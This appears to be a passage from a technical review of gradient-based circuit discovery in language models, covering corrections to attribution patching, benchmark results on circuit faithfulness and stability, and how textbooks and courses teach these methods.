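The second-order correction doesn't fix the estimate for y = min(a, 1), the saturated function that motivated EAP-IG. When a falls from 2 to 0, the true change is −1, but the gradient and the second derivative at 2 are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still 0. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it is undefined. The problem is milder for smooth functions. In the attention example above, the second-order term moves the estimate for the weight from −0.02 to −0.10, while the true change is −0.88. Recomputing the softmax gives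 that change exactly.

The correction can also overshoot when the change is large. For M(a) = a⁵ with a going from 1 to 0, the true change is again −1, but the first-order estimate is −5 and the correction adds 10, giving 5. To fix this, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and compute a new gradient and correction at each. With five steps, the estimate for a⁵ is −0.85. Five steps also give −0.8 for min(a, 1), but only because some steps start below the corner, where the gradient is 1, since the second-order terms contribute nothing.

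The errors below are for the five heads with the largest effects and are given relative to the range of effects, as in Zhang and Wang's results for AtP alone.

| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
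| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

On Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error, as in the a⁵ example, and using five steps brought it slightly below AtP's. On factual recall, IG's error on Gemma-2-2B was still near 41% with ten steps. IG in this test followed each head's own path, so with enough steps it should reproduce the patching effect exactly. Either ten steps are far too few, or something other than smooth curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

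Five steps of the correction take as many backward passes as ten steps of IG, and the two were statistically tied on most tasks. On Pythia-410M, IG with ten steps had a lower error than both Zhang and Wang's method and IG with 35 steps, so the reported advantage of their method over 35-step IG means little.

They estimate that IG would need about 25 days on one GPU per task for Llama-3.1-8B. They describe extracting every component's correction from one joint Hessian-vector product instead, but a joint product also includes interactions between components. For example, if M = xy and both values fall from 1 to 0, changing x alone lowers M by 1, which AtP predicts correctly. The joint product would add ½ to the estimate for x, making it −½ instead of −1. Getting the right correction for each component alone generally requires a separate product for each.

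### A score for unreliable estimates

The same second-order term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient · δ|

A high score means the estimate is less reliable. For a², the score is 0.5. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the cutoff errs on the side of flagging too many.

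The correction helped most clearly with L4H11, the duplicate token head in GPT-2 small that AtP ranked 27th although its measured effect ranked 7th. Its score was 1.32. The correction raised its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, which moved it up to 12th place but was still well below the measured 0.765. The top 20 then included all 20 heads with the largest measured effects, up from 19.

The score can detect errors that the correction can't fix. In the saturated attention example, the score is about 4, a clear warning, but the correction recovers little of the missing effect. Correcting only the flagged components, as Zhang and Wang propose, can save much computation only when the correction takes several steps, because computing the score already requires the term that a one-step correction adds.

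### Do the errors arise locally or downstream?

Zhang and Wang argue that methods like AtP* are incomplete because they change only the nonlinearity next to a component, while most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the whole network with that of the neuron's own activation function. The network's was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04.

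This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = M′(a) f″(z) + M″(a) f′(z)²

The first term is the local contribution, and the second is the downstream contribution. Zhang and Wang compared the left side with f″(z), omitting the factor M′(a), which measures how strongly the neuron affects the metric. M′(a) varies greatly between neurons, so the correlation could be low even if all the curvature were local.

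Their other results suggest that much of the error for neurons is local. On Pythia-410M, AtP's typical error was 35.2% for changes to a neuron's input and 4.3% for changes to its output, so most of the difference must come from the activation function between them. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons at the output for this reason. An attention head's output goes straight into the residual stream, so any nonlinearity its effect meets is downstream. For these outputs, the second-order correction reduced the typical error from 4.1% to 1.1%.

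Zhang and Wang's main comparison leaves out AtP* and RelP. A smaller test, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, includes their own version of AtP*. The error for attention heads was 4.4% with AtP, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the second-order correction. This favours the correction, but the test used head outputs, whereas the softmax step in AtP* is meant for queries and keys. There is no such comparison with RelP.

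### GIM and EAP-GP

GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax because attention can compensate for a change. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same value. Lowering one token's score moves weight to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation.

In Zhang and Wang's small test, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but in their main comparison it was significantly worse than AtP on 12 of 13 tasks. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't quite fair, because GIM aims to find faithful circuits of edges, not to estimate the effect of patching one component. In the example, patching one score has no effect, so a method that gives that score credit will give an estimate that differs from the measured effect, but a circuit that omits both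 tokens would fail. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines such hidden interactions in activation patching itself.

EAP-GP changes the path along which EAP-IG averages gradients. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient for one edge on the IOI task was almost zero along the first and last fifths of the straight path, so points there added little information. At each step, their path instead moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. Across six tasks and three sizes of GPT-2, they report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those of earlier gradient methods.

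The path can't leave a completely flat region. For min(a, 1) at a = 2, small changes in a don't affect the output, so there is no direction to follow. The method also multiplies the average gradient along a curved path by the straight-line difference between the two activations, so its scores generally lack the completeness that IG has.

### Learning from a few real patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, which shares both of Zhang and Wang's authors, uses activation patching itself to correct the estimates. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that the errors of many components on the same prompt often have the same sign. For each layer it takes these steps:

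1. Compute the AtP score of every neuron.
2. Patch 64 neurons, chosen to cover the whole range from small to large scores.
3. Find the median error of those 64 scores.
4. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest scores.
5. Add the median error to the score of every neuron not patched.

If AtP's estimates for four sampled neurons are too low by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.50, the median correction is 0.03. The mean would be 0.145 because of the single 0.50 error. The sample also has to be representative. Using the median error of only the highest-scoring neurons made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

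On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than a method that used the same amount of time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters mainly when you need accurate values for the whole layer.

The same experiments cast doubt on whether second-order corrections are worth the extra compute. These are the results for IOI, with error measured as the sum of all errors divided by the sum of all effects.

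| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| AtP* scores, with 256 neurons patched | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons, five steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching the entire layer. For attention heads in another model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 patching runs. These times may differ on other hardware and software, but correcting an estimate is hard to justify when patching is faster.

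Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on some prompts can help correct estimates on others. For factual recall, adding each head's average error on earlier prompts to its estimate reduced the error in its average effect by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any patching on the new prompts. On IOI, the same procedure increased the error by 52% in one of the two models, probably because the sample contained only cases with large AtP scores. Where the correction helped, it saved more computation than the initial measurements had used after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

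### The methods compared

| Method | Error it addresses | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP*, recomputed softmax | Saturated attention | Less than two extra forward passes | Fixed most of the missed queries and keys in a Pythia-12B example |
| AtP*, GradDrop | Effects that cancel | Up to one backward pass per layer | Rescued the worst missed neurons; less useful over many prompts |
| RelP | Normalisation, activation functions and gates | Same passes as AtP | Better correlation than AtP in 23 of 24 comparisons on IOI |
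| Second-order correction, one step | Smooth curvature | About three times AtP if done jointly; far more if done separately | Error on Llama-3.1-8B IOI fell from 19.8% to 8.4%, but on Pythia-410M IOI it rose from 22.3% to 47.5% |
| Second-order correction, five steps | Curvature over large changes | Ten backward passes per component | Error on Llama-3.1-8B IOI fell to 3.5%; little help with factual recall |
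| GIM | Compensation within the softmax | About the same as AtP | Better than AtP in one small test, worse on 12 of 13 tasks |
| EAP-GP | Flat parts of the straight path | Several forward and backward passes | Circuits up to 17.7% more faithful |
| Guided-AP | Errors shared by components or prompts | 256 patching runs per layer on a single prompt | 17% to 26% less error on Gemma-2-9B than patching alone in the same time |

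## How faithful and how stable are the circuits found with gradients?

There are three main reasons to doubt a circuit found with edge attribution patching (EAP) or its path-averaging variant, EAP-IG. The gradient may estimate the edges' effects poorly, the circuit may depend on the particular prompts and metric, and the model may have no single small circuit for the task. Patching every edge directly would fix only the first problem, so how much it would help depends on how much of the unreliability comes from the gradient.

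### A common test for circuit methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks, models and corrupted prompts. It has four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt
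- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

Researchers have used faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit preserves, for two purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help the model do the task, and others wanted to find every component that affects its performance, including harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best.

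If faithfulness is 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0.2. A faithfulness above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, usually because it leaves out components that work against that answer. Rising further above 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD.

The table gives CMD scores, so lower is better. The learned mask has one number per edge. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the model's output the same with as few edges as possible.

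| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Llama 3.1, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |

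Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and learned masks are the best ways to locate circuits, and that EAP-IG with blended prompts does best on average. On ARC Challenge, however, plain EAP outperformed both versions of EAP-IG.

The scores look better than they would if they covered only small circuits. Each score is an area computed over all circuit sizes, from no edges to every edge, so circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the size researchers usually want, account for only 2% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely below that size and worked perfectly above it would still have a CMD of about 0.02.

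### Why exact patching doesn't always win

Exact patching gave the best circuits for IOI on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen 2.5 it did far worse than the gradient methods. This suggests that gradient error isn't the main problem, although part of the reason for the Qwen result may be that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow.

Their other explanation is that exact patching measures each edge alone, whereas the test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. Exact patching can therefore miss edges that can substitute for each other. However, the mask is learned over many edges together and still wasn't the best method, so interactions between edges may not be the full explanation.

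The benchmark also includes a model trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit. For this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP scored 0.73. EAP-IG scored 0.71 with blended prompts and 0.81 with blended activations. Exact patching scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 obtained by scoring edges at random. Too few examples would push a score towards 0.5, not well below it, so exact patching probably had a more systematic problem on this model.

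More accurate estimates of single edges, such as those from the numerical corrections to attribution patching, therefore won't necessarily produce better circuits.

### Better selection and combined scores

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report a competition on this benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered eight circuit methods, without being able to see the test data.

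Mondorf and colleagues built a hybrid that averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that starts from the EAP-IG scores. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges. They resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the most positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score, using an optimisation program instead of a greedy search.

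These are the CPR scores, so higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The hybrid had the best CPR in all three cases. Better edge selection beat EAP-IG on CPR in seven of the nine model-task combinations tested. Its CMD results were mixed; for multiple choice on Llama 3.1, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

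The multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so small differences in its scores mean little. EAP-IG's CMD for Qwen 2.5 was 0.14 on the public test questions and 0.08 on the hidden ones, and this difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

Arad and colleagues find no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. For IOI on Gemma 2, EAP-IG had a CPR (average faithfulness) of 3.20 and a CMD (average distance of faithfulness from 1) of 0.04. These scores can't describe the same circuits, since an average faithfulness of 3.20 would give a CMD of at least 2.20. The circuits with the high CPR strengthen the right answer, while those with the low CMD reproduce the model's actual behaviour, so researchers have to decide which they want before they can call a circuit good.

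### New prompts from the same source

A circuit can score well and still change when someone repeats the search with other prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of a poll. They studied IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than on GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For each case they made 100 new data sets by drawing prompts with replacement from the original, and searched for a circuit using each one.

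They measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 score 80/120, or 0.67.

For IOI on GPT-2 small, even exact patching of every edge on every prompt gave effects that varied greatly from prompt to prompt. EAP and its variants added further noise, and choosing the edges amplified that noise.

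Exact patching measures an edge's effect on each prompt precisely, but it can't prevent this because the effect varies across prompts. Suppose corrupting an edge changes the metric by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. The average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.01, so it often comes out as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.03. If the cutoff for the circuit is 0.02, the edge gets in about half the time. Using more prompts reduces this sampling error.

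Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings, including whether to combine scores by mean or median, whether to replace activations with corrupted or average values, and which version of EAP to use. When they changed several settings at once for the Greater-Than task on GPT-2 small, they got many different circuits, and no method was consistently more stable than the others. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

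### A better weighting of the gradients

Some of the instability comes from the estimate itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to how EAP-IG weights gradients. EAP-IG weights the gradient equally at every blend of the two prompts, but an activation may change slowly over some blends and quickly over others.

Suppose an edge with activation a contributes min(a, 1) to the metric, and a = 2t² as t goes from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean one. The gradient is 1 until a reaches 1 at about t = 0.71, and 0 afterwards, so its average is about 0.71. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the change in activation, 2, and gives the edge a score of about 1.41, although its true effect is 1. An edge that steadily adds 1.2 would be scored correctly at 1.2 but would rank lower, despite having the larger effect.

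Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over that step and adds up the products:

score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + gₖ₋₁(aₖ − aₖ₋₁)

This is conductance, the extension of integrated gradients to internal neurons, applied to edges. With enough steps, it gives 1 and 1.2 in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate contributions, conductance always ranks edges by their patching effects, while EAP-IG's score doesn't always do so. The proof doesn't cover edges that interact, such as two edges that can replace each other.

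One stability test compared the circuits found with four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, on three tasks and four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. CEAP's circuits overlapped between sets about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were about equally faithful. Better gradient estimates can therefore reduce how much circuits vary between samples.

### The same task in different words

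Rewording the prompts is a harder test. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts for one task from several sentence templates and computed a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The template also affected the circuits for IOI and Greater-Than, and those in Pythia-160M.

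Averaging over all the templates would mix these circuits together, and the result might not describe how the model handles any one sentence, or work on a new template. In one case, the researchers tried to use a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. This claim is broader than their evidence, which covers three simple tasks on two small models. They also found the circuits with gradient estimates, so estimation error could explain some of the difference between templates. But such error alone seems unlikely to sort the prompts so neatly by template, and if the model really does use different edges, exact patching would find different circuits too.

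They also tried models trained with most weights forced to zero, hoping these would have to reuse one circuit for every template. The circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the model had learned one general procedure.

### When a terrible score is harmless

The metric can make a circuit look unstable even when little has changed. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, on single prompts. On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for some larger circuits.

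Faithfulness divides the circuit's change in the metric between the corrupted and clean prompts by the whole model's change, so it explodes when the model's change is small:

| Whole model's change | Circuit's change | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |

The circuit's error is the same in both rows. In the experiments, unfaithfulness tended to be worst on prompts where the model's change was small, even though the difference before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. Exact patching would not fix this, because the problem comes from how researchers score the circuit.

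### Circuits from paraphrases

*Beyond Patching* tries to reduce the dependence on wording by building paraphrases into the search. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), needs no corrupted prompts. It also uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, as in training, instead of its activations:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples and average the gradients over the paraphrases.
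2. For the attention heads or the MLP of each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the directions that the examples' gradients have in common. Keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
3. Score each component by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times a measure of how well the examples' gradients agree.

Suppose two heads have one weight each and two examples have the gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1). The direction (1, 0) accounts for 50/52 (96%) of the gradients' total squared length, so SCA keeps only that direction, and the first head gets the whole share. The average of the two gradients, each scaled to length 1, has a length of 0.98, so the first head scores 0.98 and the second scores 0.

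The study compared SCA with EAP-IG on twelve tasks by corrupting attention heads, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On GPT-2 small, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks. On three tasks, including Gendered Pronoun, removing 80% of the behaviour required corrupting roughly 20 to 40 heads with SCA's ranking, compared with about 5 to 15 with EAP-IG's.

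For IOI, both methods' top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit of 26. Over the whole ranking, SCA's average precision was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods, where 1 is a perfect ranking. SCA tended to miss heads that detect repeated names. On Pythia-160M, SCA did as well as EAP-IG on only about half the tasks. For Greater-Than on that model, every method's scores went far outside the normal range, as did those for a random order, because the model's own change in the metric was so small.

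SCA is useful when nobody can write a good corrupted prompt, but someone still has to choose the metric and write the paraphrases. These comparisons test how well SCA ranks heads, so they don't show whether its circuits change less than EAP-IG's when the prompts change.

### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit that appears consistently across a task's examples may be one the model needs for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this on six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it takes the 10% of components with the highest scores. The components that appear in at least half of these sets form the task's circuit. Consistency is the share of each example's set that this circuit covers. The paper measures specificity by setting a circuit's activations to zero and comparing the drop in accuracy on its own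 task with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Type of circuit | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. On Gemma 2, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

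The likely explanation is that all the tasks rely on the same MLP layers. In one Llama model, the six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was an exception, since ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

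The high consistency is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits change with the template, because the two studies count different things. For example, a circuit with edges A → C and B → D has the same four nodes as one with edges A → D and B → C, but the two circuits share no edges.

The damage from removing a circuit is measured directly, so gradient error can't distort it. But gradients determine which components are removed, and the selection depends heavily on the method. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP) had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. At least one of the two methods must therefore rank many components quite differently from exact patching. Exact patching would show which ranking is closer to the measured effects, but a shared MLP layer would still not be specific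 to one task.

### Many circuits that all work

Even with perfect measurements, there may be no single right circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A search found 85 different circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. Twenty-five ways of reading the neurons in these circuits as logic gates matched the activations exactly. The search used no gradients, so gradient error played no part in the result.

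Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection, so the number alone may overstate the disagreement. The different interpretations are more troubling, because they describe different procedures for getting the same answer. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so we don't know how many equally good circuits it has for a task like IOI.

Preferring the smallest circuit would narrow the choice, though two circuits can tie for smallest. Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a unique explanation, only that a circuit let people predict or control what the model does. Several circuits could meet that standard, but nobody could then call one of them the mechanism behind the task.

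## How do textbooks and courses teach these methods?

Students usually learn gradient attribution on image classifiers. If they learn attribution patching (AtP) at all, it tends to be in separate lessons on language models. Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* covers the image methods in its chapter *Saliency Maps*. The same methods appear in Bau's course notes, Sankaran's 2026 course notes *Saliency Maps*, Covert and Lee's 2022 University of Washington lecture *Propagation-based explanations*, and Pastor's 2026 Politecnico di Torino slides *Gradient-based explainability methods*. By contrast, a 2026 Northeastern University course on language models covers both integrated gradients (IG) and AtP.

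| Material | Methods explained | Depth of derivation | Exercises or code | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molnar | Plain gradient, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad | Detailed for ReLU units; no formula for IG or LRP | Example maps and a list of libraries | No |
| Bau | Occlusion, plain gradient, IG, Grad-CAM | Short proof that IG is complete | Captum notebook | Link to a library |
| Covert and Lee | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, IG, Grad-CAM, LRP | Taylor expansion; one LRP rule | List of packages | Brief advice |
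| Sankaran | Plain gradient, gradient × input, IG, SmoothGrad | Formulas; randomisation tests in detail | Exercises, pseudocode and Captum code | Link to a tutorial |
| Pastor | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, Grad-CAM, IG | Saturation example with numbers | None | One example sentence |
| Northeastern University | Activation patching, AtP, IG, EAP-IG | Formulas and procedures | Notebooks and class exercises | Throughout |

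### Different starting points

Molnar begins with the plain gradient because many other methods follow the same recipe. DeconvNet changes only the rule for ReLU units, Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, and SmoothGrad repeats it on noisy copies of the image. The chapter mentions IG only as an example of a method that compares an image with a baseline, and LRP only in a list of software. In one example, VGG-16 labels an octopus "eel" with a probability of 70%. The maps give different explanations for the label, and Molnar admits that there is no way to tell which is right.

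Bau starts with occlusion, presents gradients as a way to avoid the many model runs it requires, and assigns the original integrated gradients paper as a main reading. This order prepares students well for language models, where activation patching corresponds to occlusion and attribution patching (AtP) is the faster estimate.

Covert and Lee also teach removal-based methods before gradient-based ones. They explain gradient × input as a linear estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero, then read Grad-CAM as a similar estimate for internal activations. Molnar instead groups Grad-CAM with the methods that use only the gradient. Covert and Lee's reading fits the formula better, since Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by a gradient, although averaging the gradients makes the estimate rougher. AtP makes a similar estimate without the averaging, and replaces zero with an activation from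 a second prompt.

Covert and Lee are also the only ones in the table to give an LRP rule. They warn that choosing between rules takes some guesswork and that the method needs extending before it works on transformers. Their slides refer students to *Layer-wise relevance propagation: an overview* (2019), by Montavon and colleagues, for variants of the method.

They tell students that gradient methods make sense only for continuous inputs, but also list these methods as popular for language. Both statements are true because the methods take the gradient with respect to a token's embedding, which is continuous, and not with respect to the choice of token.

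Pastor has the clearest short argument for IG, using a one-input version of the saturated function from earlier sections:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

A student can work out by hand that at x = 2, gradient × input gives zero, while IG gives 1, the full change in output from x = 0.

Sankaran gives about as much space to testing the maps as to making them, and treats the randomisation tests as negative controls, like a placebo in a drug trial. The accompanying code computes an IG map for a photograph of a cockatoo, randomises the network from the top down, and compares each new map with the original. The rank correlation falls from 1 to 0.55 after the first stage, then stays between 0.50 and 0.53 through the other four. Sankaran points out the initial drop. The plateau is just as instructive, because the code discards the signs of the attributions, and IG's absolute values tend to keep the outline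 of the picture. Rerunning the test with the signs would be a good extra exercise.

### Passages that could mislead a student

The most consequential slip is in Sankaran's formula for IG, which averages the gradient along the path but doesn't multiply it by the input minus the baseline. In one exercise, students decide whether IG and the plain gradient give the same map for a linear model. The answer is "true" under Sankaran's formula but generally "false" under the original. For the investor whose capital was 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, the shortened formula gives 1.05 and 10, while IG gives $105,000 and $10,000.

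The missing factor, the input minus the baseline, also affects how students read the cockatoo maps. IG shows the bird more clearly than the plain gradient does, and Sankaran concludes from this that the gradients must be saturated. But Captum, the library used in the example, includes the factor, and multiplying by it can be enough to bring the bird's outline into the map. Comparing IG with gradient × input would distinguish the two explanations.

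The map also compares the cockatoo with a grey image, although the text suggests a black baseline of all zeros. The code doesn't specify a baseline, so Captum uses zeros. But the code has already subtracted the average colour of the training images and rescaled the result, so zero means average grey, and black is about −2.12 in the red channel.

Molnar explains saturation using a unit with two weights of −1 and a bias of 1, which computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). Molnar then describes the output as x₁ + x₂ until it levels off at 1, which doesn't match the formula. The unit outputs 0.6 at (0.2, 0.2), not 0.4, and 0 at (1, 1), not 1. The description fits the example by Shrikumar and colleagues, which subtracts the unit's output from 1.

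Several other passages in the chapter could trip up a careful reader:

- **Input shifts.** Molnar correctly says that shifting the inputs leaves the gradient unchanged, then says that the explanations changed and lists the plain gradient among the methods examined. Kindermans and colleagues found that the plain gradient map stayed the same.
- **DeconvNet.** Molnar writes that DeconvNet remembers which activations were zero on the forward pass and blocks the signal there. That is the plain gradient's rule. DeconvNet blocks negative signals, as Molnar's own formula and example show.
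- **A ReLU at exactly zero.** The text has the plain gradient pass through, while the formula and the example block it. Blocking is the usual convention.
- **Criticism of the randomisation tests.** Molnar cites Tomsett and colleagues as critics, but their experiments concerned deletion scores. Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, examined the randomisation tests themselves.

Bau suggests that Grad-CAM was the only method to pass the randomisation tests, although the plain gradient passed too. A late slide by Pastor shortens the saturation function to 1 − ReLU(x), which would give −1 at x = 2, but the calculation on the same slide uses the right function. Covert and Lee state that each unit in LRP should pass back all of its relevance, but they illustrate the method with the ε-rule, which loses some.

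Molnar and Pastor both introduce the plain gradient as the gradient of the loss, the error that training reduces, but then give a formula that uses the class score. These two gradients differ. For example, if a classifier has scores S₁ = x₁ and S₂ = x₂ and the inputs are equal, each class has a probability of ½. The gradient of S₁ is (1, 0), but the gradient of the usual loss for class 1, −log P₁, is (−0.5, 0.5). The first entry has the opposite sign, and the second is nonzero because the loss also depends on the other class's score. Covert and Lee avoid this problem by telling students, on a slide, to differentiate the prediction instead of the loss.

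### Where students meet attribution patching

Nanda's notebook is the most direct introduction, because it computes attribution patching (AtP) and activation patching side by side on indirect object identification (IOI). TransformerLens' *Tutorials* list it but warn that the project is incomplete and that AtP's estimate is bad for large activations.

The Northeastern University course teaches the method as part of a wider syllabus. Week 5, *Causal Localization*, covers activation patching first and then AtP as an estimate that takes less compute. Week 7, *Attribution*, covers methods for input tokens and includes the IG paper as a reading. In week 8, *Circuits*, students use EAP-IG to rank attention heads by their importance for recognising puns, then patch and ablate the top five to see how much of the effect those heads carry. Teaching IG just before EAP-IG makes sense because students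 then already know why one would average gradients along a path.

These pages also need some checking. Northeastern University's AtP formula uses the gradient of the loss, so a clean activation that helps the model gets a negative score, because restoring it lowers the loss. A student who looks only for high scores will miss it. Northeastern's notes on circuits describe earlier heads in the IOI circuit as steering the name movers by changing their keys, but Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads act mainly on the name movers' queries.

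Other courses cover both image methods and activation patching, but not always AtP, the formula that connects them. The listed objectives of the University of Cambridge's 2026–27 module *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* include implementing SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and IG and applying activation patching, but not AtP. A lecture in Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went straight from activation patching to ACDC, the automated search for circuits. Its slides describe ACDC as learning a mask over the model's components, but Conmy and colleagues' algorithm corrupts edges one at a time and keeps those that matter.

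Stanford's 2026 interpretability course covers input attribution in week 2 and causal mediation, which includes activation patching, in week 4. Peters, in *Interpretability*, covers IG and introduces circuits in a single lecture on language processing. The reading list for UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) includes activation patching and attribution graphs but no work on saliency maps, so students could easily think the gradient methods are new.

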